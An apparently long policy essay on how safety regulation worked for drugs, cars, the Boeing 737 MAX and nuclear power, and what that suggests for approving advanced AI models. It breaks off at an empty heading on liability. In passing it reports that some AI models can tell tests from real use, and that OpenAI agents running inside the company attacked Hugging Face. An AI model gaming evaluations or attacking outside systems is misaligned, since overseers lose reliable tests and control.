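Congress tried to reduce delays with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency aims to decide on most drugs by a deadline. By 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

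Faster reviews may have made some decisions worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the deadline drugs. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

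FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the association was not statistically significant after correction. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so tend to reach the deadline. But the most difficult drugs should be the ones that missed the deadline, and the 2008 study counted those in the comparison group. I think the deadlines probably did some harm, but how much is very uncertain.

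Faster approval could still have been good for patients overall, even if some rushed decisions were worse. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most about 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), also found a large net gain.

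These two figures are less comparable than they look. Philipson and colleagues calculated the gain in dollars and converted it into years of life, but they based the loss on harms that doctors, patients and companies reported to the FDA, and most harms go unreported.

Merck introduced the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal. If each person who died lost about 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies a total loss of more than 600,000 years, about twice the largest estimate of the gain from faster review.

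An FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But the comparison shows that the harm from one widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of years of good decisions, so an estimate based on a period without such a drug would make fast approval look safer than it is.

*Regulation* uses Vioxx to argue that drug companies have strong incentives to avoid selling dangerous drugs even without strict approval, because the lawsuits nearly ruined Merck. The penalty was indeed large, but those incentives already existed when Merck launched Vioxx, and neither they nor the FDA kept it off the market. The Center for Progressive Reform draws the more useful lesson that Congress sped up approval without improving the monitoring of drugs already on sale.

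### Safer cars and riskier driving

Car standards set a minimum level of safety but don't require approval for each new model. According to Econlib, in the mid to late 1960s the federal government required seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels.

Drivers can undo some of the benefit of car safety standards. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster or pay less attention. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect.

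Suppose a device such as a padded instrument panel cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20%. If drivers then crash 10% more often, occupant deaths still fall by 12%, since 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Drivers would have to crash 25% more often to cancel the whole benefit to occupants. But the panel doesn't protect pedestrians, so their deaths rise with the number of crashes. Researchers looking for offsetting behaviour therefore often check whether deaths outside the car went up.

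Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, looked for such an effect in national accident data. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman used data from before the standards to estimate how death rates depended on factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers, then projected what later rates would have been without the standards. Actual deaths were about as high as he projected. The national trends suggested that fewer occupants had died but more pedestrians had, though a comparison between states did not show the same pattern.

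A projection like this will make the standards look useless if it omits anything else that raised deaths after 1966. Robertson (1977) noted in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that several other researchers had found that seat belts and the federal standards greatly reduced occupant deaths.

### Later tests of offsetting behaviour

Economists who re-examined national trends mostly found that the standards had saved lives. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the standards had a substantial effect and that drivers offset little or none of the benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the devices was much larger. However, *Buckle up or slow down?*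 (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found enough offsetting to noticeably reduce the standards' benefit, though the estimate was imprecise.

Studies of individual drivers have given Peltzman more support. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) criticised earlier tests for relying on aggregate data, and followed drivers in Washington State as they acquired cars with airbags and antilock brakes. Neither device significantly reduced collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. Similarly, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. But racing drivers are an extreme case because they win by taking risks.

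Seat belt laws allow a better test because states passed them at different times. Researchers can compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one, instead of projecting a national trend. Cohen and Einav (2003) did this with data from 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had assumed. They found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks.

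*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson et al., 2023) reproduced the original result, a 4–6% fall in occupant deaths, then added 22 years of data and newer statistical methods. According to FORRT, a database of replications, the paper found that primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, reduced occupant deaths by 5–9%. This is some of the strongest evidence against the claim that riskier driving fully offsets the benefits of safety rules. But these laws make drivers use a device they already have, so the result is weaker evidence about standards that required manufacturers to install devices.

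NHTSA's own estimates come from Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), who assessed the costs and benefits of the car safety standards from 1968 to 2019. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair, they credited the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million nonfatal injuries. They valued the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at roughly $1 trillion.

I would treat these figures as an upper estimate of what the rules achieved. They come from the agency that wrote the rules, and manufacturers would have fitted some of the devices anyway. NHTSA estimated earlier that car safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, before any of the federal standards existed. If the estimates are based on how well people survive crashes, they also leave out any extra crashes that safer cars encourage.

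Still, even if three-quarters of the estimated benefit would have come without the rules, or if drivers had offset that much of it, the remaining $4.3 trillion would be over four times the cost. NHTSA also estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56% lower risk of death for its occupants than one from the late 1950s.

Peltzman accepted that car safety measures worked, but argued that drivers offset the benefit by driving less carefully. Later evidence suggests that they usually offset only part of it. People might likewise check an AI model's answers less carefully once they know it has passed a government test, which would reduce the benefit of the test without making the model's own safeguards any worse.

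### What drug approval implies for approving AI models

Several bills would require AI developers to get approval before releasing their most capable models, and supporters often compare this to the FDA's approval of drugs. Drug approval improved safety measures mainly because regulators could demand controlled trials. These trials measure a drug's harms and benefits in patients, and researchers broadly agree on how to run them. No equally trusted test exists for whether an AI model is dangerous, and some models can distinguish tests from real use.

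The formula for the two errors shows why this matters. If tests catch only a share *c* of harmful products, delay is worthwhile when

*c · m · H > (1 − m) · B · T*

In the invented drug example with a 10% chance of harm, the tests are worth the delay only if they catch at least 45% of harmful drugs. For an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, *H* may be so large that even a poor test justifies a long wait. For ordinary harms such as bad legal advice, an approval process with poor tests would have most of the drawbacks of the drug system and little of the benefit. This favours requiring approval only for the most dangerous models and abilities.

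Waiting also helps less with AI than with drugs. The FDA's caution over thalidomide worked because evidence of harm arrived from countries that had already allowed the drug. American officials could likewise learn from ordinary failures of an AI model already on sale elsewhere. But they couldn't safely learn about a catastrophe that way, because it could reach the United States too.

The part of the 1962 law that covers testing may be a better precedent for AI regulation than the part that covers sale. Thalidomide injured Americans while it was still officially experimental. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise running inside the company, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. The closest equivalent to the 1962 testing rule would require developers to show that their containment is adequate before they train a dangerous model or use it internally.

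An approval requirement could still backfire if users turned to alternatives while they waited, as some people did during the pandemic. If it covered only the leading companies' closed models, impatient users would have a reason to download an open model with weaker safeguards. The harm would depend on how capable the open models were, since a less capable one might be a poor substitute for the product under review.

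AI companies would also press for review deadlines, as drug companies did, and they would have more reason to, because a model might no longer be at the frontier after a ten-month review. A deadline does less damage if the agency has enough staff to finish the work in time. FDA reviewers judge the evidence themselves, whereas aviation regulators delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's employees. An AI agency without enough experts would also be tempted to delegate reviews to employees of the companies it regulates.

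## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By mid-March 2019, two MAX planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Both sides of the debate over AI regulation cite the case.

The fullest account of the case is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. It is harsher on both Boeing and the FAA than some other official reviews.

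### How the FAA approves a design

A manufacturer must show that a new airliner meets the FAA's safety standards before the agency issues a type certificate, which approves the design. If the manufacturer later modifies the design, it can apply to amend the old certificate. Under the changed product rule, the parts that change and the parts they affect must meet current standards, while the rest can meet older ones. The manufacturer can ask for an exception if meeting a current standard would add little to safety or be impractical.

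Boeing pays the employees who check its designs for the FAA, but these authorised representatives are supposed to act for the agency. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise it would otherwise have to hire.

### Why Boeing updated an old plane

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, and in January 2011 the head of its commercial division told employees he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from 1967. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing then chose to update the 737. One analyst estimated the update would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

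Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. If the FAA agreed, pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders by 2017 and options on 191 more planes, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

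Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training affected the design. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. They worried about its cost and that it might lead the FAA to require simulator training.

Boeing also sought an exception from the current standard for cockpit warnings. Most new airliner designs since 1982 have had a system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing staff planned to argue that adding one to the MAX would cost too much for the safety it provided. In their slides, they asked for the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story" and for the support of the authorised representatives. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

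### The software and what Boeing disclosed

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the plane can stall, meaning its wings lose lift. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when it was not too high.

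The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing mentioned it briefly in a 2012 application document, and both organisations tested it in flight. The table shows what Boeing did not tell the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What outsiders learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic | Investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots |
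| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Investigators found no evidence that the authorised representative who agreed to this told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more power at low speeds | FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours later did not know about the change |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX planes | The FAA and airlines found out after the first crash |

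FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the simulator result. The project's chief engineer later told investigators that he had not known about the result when he approved the 2016 change. He said he also had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing made that change to meet the FAA's requirements for how a plane handles near a stall, so a safety standard was part of the reason for the more dangerous version of MCAS. But the standard did not require Boeing to rely on a single sensor, and the version Boeing developed after the crashes used both sensors.

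### The two crashes

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut the power to the tail surface and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not how the crew had regained control. On the same plane the next day, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

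Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advisories within days, but neither named MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS responded to another faulty sensor and brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

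The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. According to NBC Bay Area, the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. The company also recommended the simulator training it had tried to avoid.

### Reforms and later failures

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can control a critical function without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee who checks designs on its behalf, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with them. Congress also set a two-year deadline, after which new approvals would require modern cockpit warnings. In December 2022, with two more versions of the MAX about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them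 on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022. A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found it unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's authorised representatives.

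A different kind of failure followed in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new MAX 9 shortly after an Alaska Airlines flight left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the panel for repairs and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers adequately, and that the FAA had not dealt effectively with repeated breaches of the procedure for removing parts.

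This failure fits better with a 2018 warning from Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the same factory, because it had nothing to do with pilot training or design approval. Pierson told his general manager that pressure to build planes quickly was damaging quality, and that the military would halt production over such problems. According to Pierson's testimony, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

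### Whether the rule rewarded a disguise

Boeing's records support the claim that the rules gave it a reason to present new features as old ones, because new features could trigger expensive requirements. The minutes of the June 2013 meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing played down the system's novelty to the regulator and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. This is the clearest evidence in the case of a rule making a safety measure worse.

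It is less clear that Boeing gained much by amending an old certificate. The FAA classed the MAX as a significant change in July 2012, so it was not misled about the plane as a whole. The Department of Transportation Special Committee (2020), a panel appointed by the transport secretary, asked experts whether a new certificate would have produced a safer plane, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate, arguing that a new design would have needed modern safety features such as better cockpit warnings.

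The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, took a position between these two in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule did not adequately cover how multiple changes would interact or affect pilots. The engineer has a good point about the warnings, since Boeing avoided them through an exception to that rule, but nobody can show that the warnings would have prevented the crashes.

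Without certification rules, Boeing would still have had strong reasons to reuse the 737. Much of the $7 billion it saved came from not designing a new plane, and airlines would still have wanted to save on training. However, Boeing would have had less reason to hide MCAS from pilots, because no regulator could have required simulator time after learning about it.

### Whether the FAA delegated too much

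Several investigations criticised the FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, but investigators found no evidence that any told the FAA. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the Inspector General found that the system did not make the representatives independent enough of Boeing.

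Aviation Today's *737 MAX Special Committee Report Seeks FAA Workforce Design Review Improvements* (2020) reports, however, that the FAA kept control of the MCAS design approval for several years before delegating it to Boeing. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the international panel's conclusion that the FAA, because of its limited involvement, did not understand MCAS well enough to judge Boeing's plans. More direct supervision would have helped only if the FAA had enough specialists and Boeing had told them about the 2016 change.

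Delegation helps explain why the FAA missed the flaw, but it doesn't show that the plane was less safe than it would have been without certification. In an unregulated market, Boeing's own employees would have done all the checking before sale, unless customers or insurers demanded more. Certification could still have made the plane less safe if airlines and foreign regulators relied on the FAA's approval and checked less themselves.

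### Whether competition would have produced the shortcut anyway

Competition led Boeing to update the 737 and pressured it to do so quickly and cheaply. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

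The rules gave Boeing no reason to leave the MAX's sensor alert broken. The approved design included a working alert, so the FAA required one on every MAX. Boeing still planned to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, and had delivered about 200 planes without a working one by the time of the first crash. Commercial pressure or carelessness could explain this, but a desire to avoid recertification can't.

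The market did eventually penalize Boeing. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest discount it could have owed Southwest. If that discount had been all Boeing stood to lose by being open about MCAS, a company that cared only about profit would have taken the risk only if it thought the chance of such a disaster was below about 2%. The risk of such a large loss did not prevent the crashes, at least partly because people making the decisions did not understand the danger.

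Investors did not correct the mistake after the first crash either. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the first crash to $440 nine days before the second. This counts somewhat against Tabarrok's argument that asset prices make companies look further ahead than governments, although share prices also reflect many things besides safety.

Competition was probably Boeing's main motive, the training rule made it more profitable to hide information about MCAS, and weak oversight let the flaw through. The evidence does not suggest that Boeing would have designed MCAS more carefully without a regulator, but the company might have told pilots more about it.

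### The industry's safety record

The MAX crashes were an exception to a long improvement in aviation safety. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced a one in 13.7 million risk of death per boarding from 2018 to 2022, down from one in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. The later period includes both crashes.

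This record makes it hard to argue that certification has made flying dangerous, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rules. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasting also helped, and airlines and manufacturers would have adopted some of them without being required to. No large country has had regulated and unregulated airline industries side by side to compare.

American airline deregulation was not a test of removing safety regulation, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. In 1978 Congress began to remove federal control over fares and routes, but the FAA kept its safety rules. Critics thought price competition would make airlines cut corners. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes a lawyer who claimed in 1990 that it had already harmed safety.

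Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. In one version of her analysis, the accident rate, adjusted for flight length and other factors, fell by about 7% a year, or almost 90% over the period. So more competition did not prevent safety from improving while minimum safety standards remained in place.

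Rose also tested whether airlines with weaker finances had more accidents. In simplified form, her model is

*A = D · exp(a − 0.97 · m)*

where *A* is an airline's expected number of accidents in a year, *D* is its number of flights, *m* is its operating profit in the previous year as a share of revenue, and *a* stands for the other factors. If *m* rises by 0.076, which is a typical difference in her data, expected accidents fall by about 7%. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that would mean going from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

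This estimate is imprecise, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is unlikely to exist simply because good managers produce both profits and safety. The link was strongest for smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones, possibly because the FAA watches them more closely. If so, safety rules can protect passengers from financial pressure on airlines, but only where the regulator enforces them well.

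Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a Brigham Young University news release. The riskiest airlines were close to their profit targets, perhaps because managers could still reach the target by trimming safety spending. Boeing, under pressure to meet cost and schedule goals, resembled these airlines more than it resembled a failing company.

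Market pressure on airlines to be safe also has limits. The economist Ian Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, though it is arguably the most important quality they can offer. He attributes this to market failures that leave the main airlines about equally safe.

### A new AI model presented as a minor update

If a law required approval for new AI models but let updates keep the original model's approval, companies would have a reason to pass off new models as updates, as *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts. A hospital that had to recheck its software whenever it adopted a new model would also prefer a supplier that called the model an update, much as Southwest preferred a plane that required no simulator training for its pilots.

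But an AI regulator could remove most of this incentive by requiring the same tests for every sufficiently capable model, whatever the developer calls it. Alexander estimates that testing would cost $25 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Treating every modified airliner as a new design would be far more expensive, so aviation regulators have a stronger reason to let manufacturers build on old approvals.

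The changed product rule would also work badly for AI. Boeing could give the FAA a list of 201 significant differences between the MAX and its predecessor. An AI developer can list changes to its training methods, but it can't reliably list the resulting changes in the model's behaviour. Even an honest developer could therefore describe a dangerous model as a minor update, which is another reason to test the whole model each time.

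A dangerous AI model would also be harder to recall than an aircraft. After the second crash made the danger obvious, regulators grounded every MAX within days. AI regulators could order a company to switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but they couldn't recall one that people had already downloaded.

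## Nuclear power

Serious nuclear accidents are very rare, and one can do more damage than the plant's owner could pay for. That makes nuclear power the closest historical case to the AI catastrophes that supporters of regulation worry about. The federal government has regulated American reactors from the start, so nobody can compare them with an unregulated industry. But researchers can compare reactors before and after two changes. The rules changed greatly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and twenty years later many plants passed to owners with different financial incentives while the safety rules stayed in place.

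### The accident at Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave the safety work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut the flow from the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

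The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radiation. GAO's *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History* (1980), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that several studies found that the accident had a negligible effect on people's physical health.

The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut the flow of water. That reactor was running at 9% of full power and suffered no damage. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned of the incident.

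### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) found serious faults in how the NRC licensed and inspected plants. Applicants had to analyse what would happen if one system failed, but not if two failed independently, as they did at Three Mile Island. The NRC also reviewed "safety-related" equipment strictly but mostly exempted other equipment, even though some of it could affect safety.

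The NRC paid much more attention to equipment than to people. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the operators' training met the agency's standards, but the commission called those standards shallow. Enforcement was also weak. The NRC proposed to fine the plant's owner $155,000, the most the law allowed.

The commission also concluded that the volume of NRC rules led companies to concentrate on meeting them instead of thinking systematically about safety, a finding that critics of regulation can cite. Some rules, combined with the way states set electricity prices, may have discouraged companies from proposing improvements. The focus on compliance resembles 1a3orn's story of Alice, whose manager makes her stop searching for dangerous capabilities so that she can satisfy an outdated requirement.

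Added safety equipment can also cause accidents directly. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), argue that each new device in a plant interacts with the others, sometimes in ways that create new dangers. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, the builders added zirconium plates late in the project at the urging of federal safety advisers. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

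The Kemeny Commission recommended that a restructured regulator set strict standards. Because compliance alone does not guarantee safety, it also recommended that the industry set and police further standards of its own. It wanted companies to collect and share what they learned from running their plants. It also proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more authority.

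### The industry's own inspectors

In December 1979 the companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect each site about every two years. Around 2010 a typical team had 20 people and spent two weeks at the plant. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that visit.

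Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title comes from a speech in which the head of one electricity company told the others that each was a hostage of the rest, because an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

INPO relied heavily on embarrassment. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive whom Rees interviewed about INPO's annual meetings. The executive said that INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every company's score, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and that nobody wanted his peers to see him as a poor performer.

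At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees noticed that their wording was remarkably tactful, because chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt reports. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its later chief executive, James Ellis, said that discussions became more candid. However, because the reports are confidential, people who live near a plant cannot use them.

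A poor score could embarrass a company and cost it money. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the score could affect what a company paid the industry's collective insurer. The commentator Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

Ellis told investigators in 2010 that automatic shutdowns at American plants had fallen from about seven a year at each reactor to none at the average one, while workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO shares credit for these improvements with the NRC, which made substantial changes of its own in the decade after the accident. Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers, which put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing schemes that rewarded reliable plants.

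### Whether INPO needed the regulator

Some free-market writers want INPO to do much more of the NRC's job. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the American Institute for Economic Research, proposes letting market conditions determine both insurance and safety. On the blog MasterResource, Bradley suggests demoting the NRC in favour of INPO.

The best-known example of INPO's power is its intervention at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly found serious problems there, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to fix them. INPO eventually set up a panel of industry executives, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted.

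But the NRC had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The managers left while the plant was idle, and the company could not restart it without the NRC's permission. The company lost money every day the plant stayed shut, which gave its board a strong reason to listen to its peers.

INPO had no legal power to close a plant, though it sometimes persuaded owners to do so. Even its influence through insurance depends partly on federal rules. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the agency requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to stabilise and clean up the site after an accident. The NRC added this requirement after Three Mile Island. Only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, now provides the cover. Without the requirement, an owner who disliked INPO's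 demands could have gone uninsured.

The shared fear of another accident also depended on government, because nuclear plants cannot run without its permission. The federal inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered whether oil companies could have their own version of INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the inquiry's report noted that the oil and nuclear industries both rely completely on government permission to operate. William Reilly, who co-chaired the inquiry, called INPO a complement to government regulation and "not a substitute".

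*Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests that the regulator's scrutiny itself improved safety. It found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review had fewer reportable safety events later, even after controlling for many other differences. Review length was not random, so something else may explain part of the link. Still, if long reviews had mostly diverted engineers from real safety work, we would expect those reactors to have had more safety events.

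INPO and the NRC together could still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner layer. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart. The NRC had considered ordering an earlier shutdown to inspect the reactor, but let the plant run several weeks longer.

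INPO is therefore good evidence that self-regulation can improve safety when a regulator backs it, but much weaker evidence that self-regulation could replace a regulator, since INPO has never operated without the NRC.

### Selling plants into competitive markets

Starting in the late 1990s, several US states let electricity companies compete on price, and about half of the country's reactors passed from regulated utilities to independent power producers. State commissions set the regulated utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold power at market prices. The NRC's safety rules applied to both kinds of owner. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

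Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the reactors that changed hands with those that did not. If *S* is the average number of unsafe events at the reactors that were sold and *R* the number at the others, the estimated effect of the sales is

*(S after − S before) − (R after − R before)*

In a hypothetical example, events fall from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales is a fall of 0.1 events a year, which is the drop of 0.4 at the sold reactors minus the drop of 0.3 at the others. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

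Hausman also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology, and looked at several measures of safety:

- unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the NRC
- the radiation that workers received.

All of the safety indicators improved at the sold reactors relative to unsold reactors, although the estimates are imprecise because safety incidents are rare. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that the same sales raised output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the sold reactors ran for more hours in which something could go wrong.

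Hausman's explanation is that a competitive market makes an outage expensive. Taylor and Wolak put a nuclear plant's running cost at about $15 per megawatt-hour and typical market prices at $50–60. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $1 million a day above its running costs, and it loses all of that if a fault or an NRC order shuts it down. A regulated utility might recover much of that loss from its customers.

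The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the method and data. The effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The dispute is over whether safety improved or stayed about the same, and neither answer supports the fear that competition made the plants more dangerous. The new owners often ran several plants, so their experience may explain some of the gain.

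The result does not show what would happen without safety rules, because governments removed economic controls but kept minimum safety standards, as with airlines after 1978. Hausman writes that strict regulation is "clearly always needed", partly because owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and that the financial incentive depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, only smaller events that presumably rise and fall with it.

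Market incentives can also make reactors less safe. Taylor and Wolak note that electricity prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour, so its owner has a strong reason to postpone a shutdown that safety requires. Hausman adds that an owner about to close a plant for good may skip repairs because it has little future profit to protect.

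### The limit on liability

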